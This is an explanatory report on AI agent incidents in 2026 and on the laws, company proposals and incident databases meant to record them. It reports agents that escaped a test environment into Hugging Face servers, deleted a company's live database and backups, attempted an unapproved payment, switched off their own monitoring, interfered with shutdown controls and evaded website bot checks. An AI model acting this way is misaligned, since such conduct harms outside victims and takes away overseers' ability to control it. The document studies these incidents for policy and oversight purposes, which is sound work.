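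In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) quotes the Force's leaders as refusing to tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But their statement created no penalty and did not specify which incidents count or how soon "immediately" is. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The meeting built on an accord that company leaders signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

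At that meeting Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon and one of the Force's leaders, took on the job of building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling the government's approach. If the federal government sets a firm reporting standard, it could replace part of the state rules, since SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

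The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day are more precise about what to report. Three of the ten concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Under others, companies should prepare by agreeing on criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, rehearsing their reporting, and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. The police in Philadelphia could have reported the false tip through such a channel if they had known whose model sent it.

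The Hugging Face breach meets the agencies' definition of a control incident because nobody told the agents to leave the test environment, and the definition does not require an injury or a released model. The visa applications and the false tip look like control incidents too. The US government therefore has a definition that covers these 2026 events, but it lets companies decide whether to act on it.

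### The promise of lighter liability

The administration has since turned to encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats, including incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. A presidential memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to promote such reports. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, explains that agencies should propose ways to reduce the legal risk of reporting, while companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. Companies cannot rely on this planned safe harbour until agencies have changed their policies.

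It is unclear whether a developer could use it to report its own agents. The memo follows advice that the Force issued in November. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes that advice as offering at least 12 months of regulatory relief to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, if they report in good faith. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) likewise refers to critical infrastructure operators that have suffered attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the advice very differently, as telling regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

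Who would benefit in the Hugging Face case depends on which reading is correct. If the relief is for victims, Hugging Face could report without fear of its regulators, and OpenAI would gain nothing. If LeMagIT is right, OpenAI would be among the main beneficiaries. The first reading has more support and fits the administration's stated worry about hackers using AI.

Accounts also conflict on whether the older law that the memo is meant to supplement has expired. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they give threat data to the government. Stan writes that Congress let these protections lapse in January. In *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean news report on the memo, 정 (2026) says that they run until 11 December. In *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, Geller (2026) also treats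 the expiry as still to come, so the later date is more likely. Either way, the act covers threat data, and a company's account of its own agent's misconduct does not fit that category well.

### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

Huxiu remarks that if a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would have been a series of crimes. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Fischer and Presta observe that it is hard to identify a responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

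The statute is hard to apply here because AI agents accessed Hugging Face, and a court cannot convict an AI model, which is not a person. It could convict OpenAI's staff only if they intended the access, but they meant the agents to work offline on practice machines. Parts of the statute punish damage that someone causes recklessly or even by accident, but those parts still require intentional access, so carelessness about a sandbox is not enough.

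A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, which US courts can treat as equivalent to knowledge. It requires a person to believe that something is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, but it says its staff misjudged what they were seeing, which is closer to negligence than to deliberate avoidance. Evidence that a manager had understood the risk to outsiders and told staff not to look further would strengthen the prosecutor's argument, but only someone with access to internal messages could find it.

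Intent is less of an obstacle in civil claims, because a company can be liable for negligence without having intended anything. But civil claims do little to reveal incidents, because a victim can't sue until it knows about the intrusion and who was behind it, and some of the victims in 2026 had noticed nothing.

Data-breach laws are similarly limited, because they generally apply only to personal data and to the organisation that held it. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

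### Australia and the state attorneys general

Australia's data-breach scheme requires an organisation to give notice when personal information it holds has leaked and serious harm to someone is likely. OpenAI had nothing to report under the scheme, because the statistics portal belonged to the government and no evidence has emerged that personal records leaked. The government responded with a public rebuke from the prime minister and an inquiry into what the agent did on the portal.

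In the United States, state attorneys general have investigated AI companies even where reporting laws did not require a report. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September over incidents involving the company and its models, although state officials had said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. Bonta argues that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development" or once in service.

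A subpoena can obtain documents that a company would never put in a report, but it comes after the public knows that something went wrong, and it serves one state's investigation. Bonta and more than 20 other attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, citing the incidents at the leading laboratories. Congress could set one reporting threshold and one recipient of reports for the whole country, which no state can do.

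### China, India and South Korea

None of these three countries has a rule written for control incidents, though all have reporting duties that could catch some of them.

China has the shortest deadlines. Under national measures in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a cybersecurity incident above a certain severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The operator of the network where the incident occurs must report it, which in the Hugging Face case would be Hugging Face. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) urged Chinese regulators to also require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies. They argued that such policies would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency system.

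India has no general AI statute, but its computer emergency response team issued binding directions in 2022 that may come closest to covering a break-out. Companies must report listed cyber incidents, including unauthorised access to computer systems, within six hours of noticing or being told of them. The directions do not expressly limit this duty to victims. An Indian developer that found its agent inside another company's servers might therefore have to report it, although the directions were plainly written with outside attackers in mind.

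South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at developers themselves. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation must assess risks throughout a system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They send the results to the science ministry, but the act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. A separate Korean law requires a company to report an intrusion into its own systems within 24 hours.

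## What are AI companies asking for, and why are their motives doubted?

The leaders of several companies whose agents caused the incidents of 2026 now want stricter rules for their industry than any law in force imposes. They disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release. Some of their proposals would have made little difference to the incidents.

### The call for a slower pace

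On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI does a growing share of building the next AI, and Amodei fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly as those in the break-in, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

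Amodei does not want to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, who would work inside each company with an employee's access, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for recording incidents, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only by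 searching its transcripts after OpenAI's announcement.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call the same day and matched the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman soon added that the shift would be worth its drawbacks (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). He also wrote that "Pacing is not stopping" and said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*).

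What Altman wants from the law is less clear. The International Bar Association reports that he would welcome safety requirements for frontier laboratories, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026) reports that he trusts the industry to handle safety itself. In November he proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", but conceded that applying them would take some judgement. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI supports compulsory incident reporting and independent testing, but is warier than Anthropic of giving the government more power to block a model.

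Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

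He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His Anthropic colleagues Jack Clark and Marina Favaro sounded more open to one in June, when they asked for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier work together, as Quartz reported.

### The White House Accord

The companies' agreement in September led to a voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

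*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the main commitments of the accord, which has four steps. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. He also told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

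An auditor with good access might have caught the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. But an audit report that goes to a company's own board does not reach the organisation whose server an agent broke into, or other developers who could learn from it. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

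Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, prefers technical safeguards to new legal limits, and it opposes one kind of emergency brake, a kill switch built into the chip. In August 2025, when US lawmakers were considering ways to control exported chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. His argument hardly applies to a software brake that an operator controls. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose limits on computing power, because it sells the chips.

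### What Microsoft wants from Congress

Microsoft was not among the first signatories, and its president, Brad Smith, soon called such pledges a good step but no longer enough. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a BBC interview, released on 11 October, in which Smith asked for three measures. The first is an emergency brake on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. The second is a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell the victims when agents "break loose" and enter their systems. The third, which he called the most important, is government approval of frontier models before release, which he compared to the inspection of milk and aircraft.

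Two days later in Dublin, he repeated the demand for "real and effective safety standards", according to AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The duty to tell victims addresses the incidents most directly, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing before the company contacted them. Sign-off before release fits less well, because most of the incidents happened before a release, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Government testers have had trouble too. One of the August disclosures concerned a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Smith called the best in the world at testing models.

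On 8 December Microsoft turned these ideas into a plan for Congress, introduced by Smith (2026) in *AI safety can't wait*. *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as the most urgent plea yet from a big technology company. Smith wants a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the US government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. The plan has five steps: limits on the most dangerous capabilities, compulsory government testing of frontier models, customer identity checks by cloud providers, preparation for incidents, and international cooperation.

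The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), makes more proposals about incidents than Smith did in his interview. It would separate three activities: compulsory reporting of "defined critical incidents", joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. Each agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would keep records that others can verify, which would help establish whether an agent or an attacker caused a payment like the shop's $400 purchase. But the paper's summary does not define a critical incident, and California's law shows how much depends on that definition. The summary also omits Smith's October demand that victims be notified.

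Smith favors firmer bans than the white paper does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Smith wants to bar private companies entirely from AI designed to break encryption and from AI that improves itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. The white paper's summary proposes graduated limits on self-improving AI and an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

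In the table, a dash means that the statements described above do not ask for the measure.

| Proposal | Record | Notice to victims | Brake | Approval before release | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September and November | Embedded evaluators report incidents | – | – | Compulsory testing and auditing | Yes, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build the next |
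| Altman and OpenAI, September to November | Compulsory incident reporting | – | – | Independent testing; wary of a power to block | Yes, with limits that change as AI improves |
| White House Accord, September | Auditors report to each company's board | – | – | – | – |
| Smith, October | Compulsory incident reports | Yes | Yes, for autonomous devices and critical infrastructure | Yes | – |
| Microsoft, December | Compulsory for critical incidents; protected sharing of near misses | – | Yes, outside the model, for high-consequence systems | Yes, with a power to halt releases | Limits on self-improving AI |
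| Nvidia | – | – | Opposes one built into chips | – | – |

### What came of the calls of 2023

Altman and Smith had both asked for regulation three years earlier. In May 2023, in his first appearance before Congress, Altman suggested that a federal agency license the most capable models. Days later Smith published a blueprint that included "safety brakes" for AI in critical infrastructure and a system for checking who uses powerful models (Gulf Today, *Microsoft chief calls for humans to rule AI safeguard critical infrastructure*, 2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* lists licensing for powerful models among the blueprint's points. In September Smith (2023) told a Senate committee that Microsoft supported a proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licensing by an independent oversight body.

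Congress did not pass a licensing law. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and President Biden added some requirements by executive order, but the Trump administration dismantled most of his measures in 2025. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a Senate hearing how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, he said it would be "disastrous". Smith has been more consistent. The brakes and customer checks he proposed in 2023 both reappear in the December plan, so he is less likely to have invented them to suit the mood of 2026, although a company risks little by repeatedly asking for a law that Congress shows no sign of passing.

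### Who would gain from the rules

A safety test costs roughly the same whoever built the model, so a company with large revenues can afford it more easily than a start-up can. Critics usually cite this difference when they accuse big firms of asking for regulation to hold back smaller ones. In *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, Endicott (2026) makes that accusation against Microsoft and adds that the company does not follow the rules it has just proposed to Congress.

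One part of Microsoft's plan counts against the charge. Testing would be compulsory only at what the company calls the "true frontier". Constantin reports that the plan would exempt open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. A small firm that adapts an open model would therefore escape the tests, but the rivals that the leaders have most reason to fear, well-funded challengers trying to catch up, would still have to take them.

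Microsoft could gain or lose from such laws. It sells software that gives agents identities and manages their permissions, so a law requiring both would bring it customers. But it owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and blocking an OpenAI release could reduce the value of that stake. Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like his. It would be odd for a cloud provider to propose this purely for profit, though he raised it only as a possibility and the date is some way off.

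Amodei faces a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A general slowdown would help whichever company is ahead to stay there. Karpf objects to who would decide on restraint, not to restraint itself.

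Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wants to bend the rules in its own favour. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because recruits and customers reward those practices and rivals then copy them. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily verify that, but they can check whether the evaluators are in place and whether the promised training delay happens.

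Companies' actions on bills are better evidence of their motives than essays are. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The committee says it wants one national framework in place of separate state laws. This position is coherent, but until Congress passes such a framework, defeating state laws leaves companies with fewer duties.

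### Why no company slows down alone

The companies' main answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that competition prevents any one of them from holding back alone. If one laboratory waits three months before using a new model in its research, its rivals gain three months on it. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the industry had to put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a coordinated plan. The laboratories' quick endorsement of Amodei's call fits this account, since each could speak up safely once the others had. But endorsing the idea required no action from them, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned within days that putting it into practice would be harder.

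Antitrust law is an obstacle because an agreement among competitors to delay their products can look very much like a cartel, even if safety is the motive. Amodei has therefore asked for a US antitrust waiver, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. A waiver would also let the market leaders discuss when to launch products and give them a good excuse to make everyone else wait. A legal speed limit would avoid this because each company could follow it without making a deal with its competitors.

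Anthropic's own steps suggest that the competitive penalty for a short delay is bearable. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run. That is weak evidence, since it is one morning's price for a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks. The wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone, and the competition argument would predict that gap.

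The same argument does not excuse slow disclosure. OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the Medicare portal a month earlier without giving its rivals any technical advantage. Doing so might have embarrassed the company, but it would not have required a pact with other laboratories. The companies could therefore start notifying victims now, whatever Congress does about the rest.

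### The case against new law

The Trump administration has argued since 2025 that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it described AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the plan called for removing regulations and taking a state's AI rules into account when awarding federal money. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration added that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Microsoft's critics raise the same worry about small firms to make the opposite argument.

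The White House's 2026 proposals to Congress follow from these arguments. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, they would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. Such a law could still require reports or tests, but an existing agency would have to administer them.

Daryl Flack, a partner at Avella Security, told the International Bar Association that if officials treat anything that slows development as a barrier to innovation, security and accountability can be left until later. Fiona Phillips, who leads the AI practice at Marks & Clerk, said that governments lack the developers' expertise and cannot see what is happening inside their models. Microsoft would answer that governments should build that capacity with help from industry. Until governments do, official approval might reassure the public more than it should.

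The administration's objection is strongest against requiring approval, which can delay a product for weeks while foreign competitors carry on. It is much weaker against a duty to report an incident or warn a victim, because neither delays a release.

The administration has not left the companies alone in practice either. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, although no statute set a test that the models had failed. In July, Smith had already called Washington's approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. In December he praised the informal interventions but asked Congress to write testing into law. Under a written rule, a company would at least know which test its model had failed, and it could appeal.

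## What do the existing databases of AI incidents record?

Several public collections of AI incidents exist, but no law requires anyone to report to them. Their editors work mostly from what newspapers, courts, researchers and companies have published. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these collections and adds a fifth, which covers only agents. The table lists those five and the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. A dash marks a detail that the published descriptions named below do not give.

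| Collection and operator | What qualifies | Where entries come from | Main fields | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID); Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Documents that the public submits and editors review | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Incident numbers up to 1,697 in September 2026 |
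| AIAAIC; an independent project that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019 | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public sources, which editors select by hand | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | – |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor; OECD | Events that caused, or could plausibly cause, listed kinds of harm | News articles, which language models select | Harm type, severity, people affected, country, industry, autonomy | More than 14,000 entries in mid-2026 |
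| AI Incident Tracker; MIT AI Risk Initiative | Whatever the AIID has accepted | The AIID | Type of risk, cause, severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act | 1,600 incidents |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database; – | Incidents involving autonomous agents | – | – | 30 incidents in October 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry; researchers at Anaconda, a software company | Public failures, attacks and demonstrations involving agents | 17 kinds of public source | Agent's role, trigger, autonomy, safeguards, outcome | 487 records |

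### How an event becomes an entry

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID). It opened in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anyone can submit a document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. For example, a document about a lawsuit over a crash goes in the entry for the crash. The database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

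The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. An incident must involve a specific event, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and an AI system without which that harm would probably not have happened in the same way. A near miss, which the guide calls a near harm, counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, the editors record a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

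That rule would probably exclude the shop's $400 payment, which an employee refused to approve, because the approval step was a safeguard working as designed. The AIID's rules also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, even those that meet NIST's definition of a control incident, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring in a laboratory.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses language models for most of the work that editors would otherwise do. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups each day concern AI. A small model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm,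 and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and if most articles in a group receive a different label from the group's, the group's label is changed to match. Another model uses three of the articles to write the summary and fill in the fields. The OECD does not verify the articles' content.

The blocked payment could enter this monitor as a hazard if a newspaper wrote about it. But the category is much wider than near misses. The OECD classes one article as a hazard even though it reported no event, only a warning about how much data agents can access.

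The OECD has also designed a form that any country could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, chosen from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. Countries can adapt the form to their own laws, and companies are not required to fill it in. The OECD is building a submission process around the form, which would give the monitor a source other than the news.

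MIT's tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's incidents, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains, and adds no events of its own. The labels let users sort 1,600 incidents by cause or severity, which is hard to do with the AIID's own descriptions.

Only the last two collections in the table are about agents. Mawson reports that the 30 Vienna cases go back to 2022 and include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers agents along with many other kinds of incident. In mid-September 2026, the five latest incidents on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, were two cases of a police officer misusing licence-plate readers, a false note in a patient's record, a set of sexual deepfakes and a knife attack whose planner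 had used ChatGPT.

### One deleted database under two schemes

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental management platform. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool, and the deletion led to a 30-hour outage. The OECD monitor's entry on the deletion is *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The table compares this entry with the one that an editor following the AIID's guide would probably write.

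| | OECD monitor | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Incident, because the company and its customers suffered harm | Incident, because a specific event caused more than inconvenience |
| Companies involved | In the summary | In separate fields: Anthropic and Cursor's maker as developers, PocketOS as deployer |
| Those harmed | Broad types of people affected | PocketOS and its customers |
| System | AI task and level of autonomy | Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor, tagged as an AI coding assistant and an AI agent system |
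| Wording | The agent misinterpreted a routine task | The agent "reportedly" did so |
| Later evidence | Articles from about the first four days | Any later report, added to the same entry |

The AIID's version is better for working out who was responsible, and it distinguishes allegations from established facts. The OECD's version is easier to compare across countries and industries, and it has a standard field for autonomy, which the AIID covers only in an optional classification.

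Neither scheme requires the facts an engineer would want first: exactly what the user had asked for, how the agent got permission to delete the backups, and whether anybody had to approve the command. If the permissions were too broad, PocketOS could have prevented the loss by narrowing them. If the agent had found someone else's credentials, as the shop's agent found the company card, the remedy would be storing them elsewhere.

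Similar cases are also hard to find. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent at Replit, another coding service, that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. The AIID links incidents as "variants" only when they involve the same system, so the two deletions would not be linked this way, though an editor could still mark them as related. Kumar's registry has a field for the kind of trigger, so a search for harmful actions without an attacker should find both.

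### Press reports, countries and duplicates

The AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all depend on somebody publishing an account of an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes all three as consisting of incidents in publicly available news media. This slightly overstates the AIID's reliance on news, since its editors prefer a court filing or a company's own disclosure where one exists. No public database could have included the January break-in by one of Anthropic's models before the company disclosed it in September.

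This dependence also affects studies that use the data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* collected 9,705 entries from the three databases and classified 6,893 of them by how people and organisations responded. The press reports lawsuits, fines and public statements but usually not unannounced engineering fixes, so the study describes the responses visible to the press. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too few incidents themselves.

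According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, only 2% of the AIID's incidents occurred before deployment, whereas most of the cases behind the calls of 2026 happened in tests. Press coverage may explain the low share, since outsiders rarely see tests. The AIID's rules also exclude many tests that go wrong.

Some lists of agent incidents therefore rely on other sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share is due more to how much it publishes than to how its models behave. METR adds that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

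*Incident Investigations*, by the research organisation Transluce, uses the traces that agents leave on the public internet. One post, published in October 2026, is a volunteer's account of agents that tried to get round bot checks on websites during benchmark runs. These traces can reveal incidents that no company has disclosed, but they may not show who was responsible. Another post, about agents searching old newspapers, lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

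Coverage is uneven across countries and languages, and nobody has measured this well. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AIID. Of the five incidents on its September front page, three were American, one Australian and one Swiss. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and do not record where an event took place, so their registry cannot be used to measure the imbalance between countries. A country with no entries may have had no incidents or may have few reporters who cover AI.

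Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. Kumar's team began with 602 candidates and merged 115, about one in five, because they described an event already on the list. The OECD's monitor is particularly prone to duplicates because it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. The Hugging Face break-in stayed in the news for months, so the monitor could count it more than once.

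The monitor can also make the opposite mistake and combine separate events in one entry. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry from September, combines the July attack on Hugging Face with the takeover of DseWiki, a German programming site on which OpenAI's agents posted more than 18,000 messages. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a general trend rather than a particular event, so the AIID's editors would reject it.

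Even comparing the databases by size can mislead. Globaia, which maps types of AI failure, lists the monitor as having 14,000 entries and the AIID as having more than 5,000, but the AIID figure is apparently its number of reports, which is about four times its number of incidents.

The databases' labels are also less reliable than they look. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least that well with the consensus the reviewers eventually reached. On risk levels under the EU AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance until the team rewrote the instructions. The best model then matched the human baseline, but it was tested on the same ten incidents the team had used to improve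 the instructions, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on the other 1,590.

Larger studies increasingly rely on such labels. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD into 1,901 incidents to compare each one with what the companies involved had disclosed about their risks. Two Claude models did the coding. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than agreement between unrelated coders would be, since models from one developer may make the same mistakes.

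### Counts without a measure of use

CSET counted just over 1,200 incidents in the AIID in 2025, and by September 2026 the database's incident numbers had reached 1,697. None of the databases records how much people use AI, so their counts don't give a rate of incidents per use, and the increase doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

If agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and cause 100 incidents, the rate is 10 incidents per million tasks. If they carry out 50 million tasks the next year and cause 200 incidents, the rate is 4 per million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by 60% because the number of tasks has grown fivefold.

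That calculation assumes that the database catches the same share of incidents in both years. The number it records is really a product:

recorded incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents recorded

The same figures would mean that the true rate fell by 80% if companies started searching their logs and the share of incidents recorded doubled, but by only 20% if companies grew warier of reporting and the share halved. A database that includes neither the number of tasks nor the share of incidents recorded can't show which happened. A government would also want the count as well as the rate, because a lower rate doesn't help the extra 100 victims.

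The incident rate also depends on what counts as use. In Anthropic's July review, about one hacking test in 47,000 had led to a break-in. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned later include all four break-ins, the rate is about one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower. The July figure is more useful for somebody planning another hacking test, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate for ordinary use.

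Public figures on agent use are much less detailed than this. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users. Neither figure measures how many tasks the agents performed, or how many involved a payment or a live database.

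*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes a reasonable case that the counts are still useful. So much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a minimum count for most kinds of harm. A minimum is enough to justify paying attention to a problem, but not to determine whether the problem is getting worse or whether one company's agents are safer than another's.

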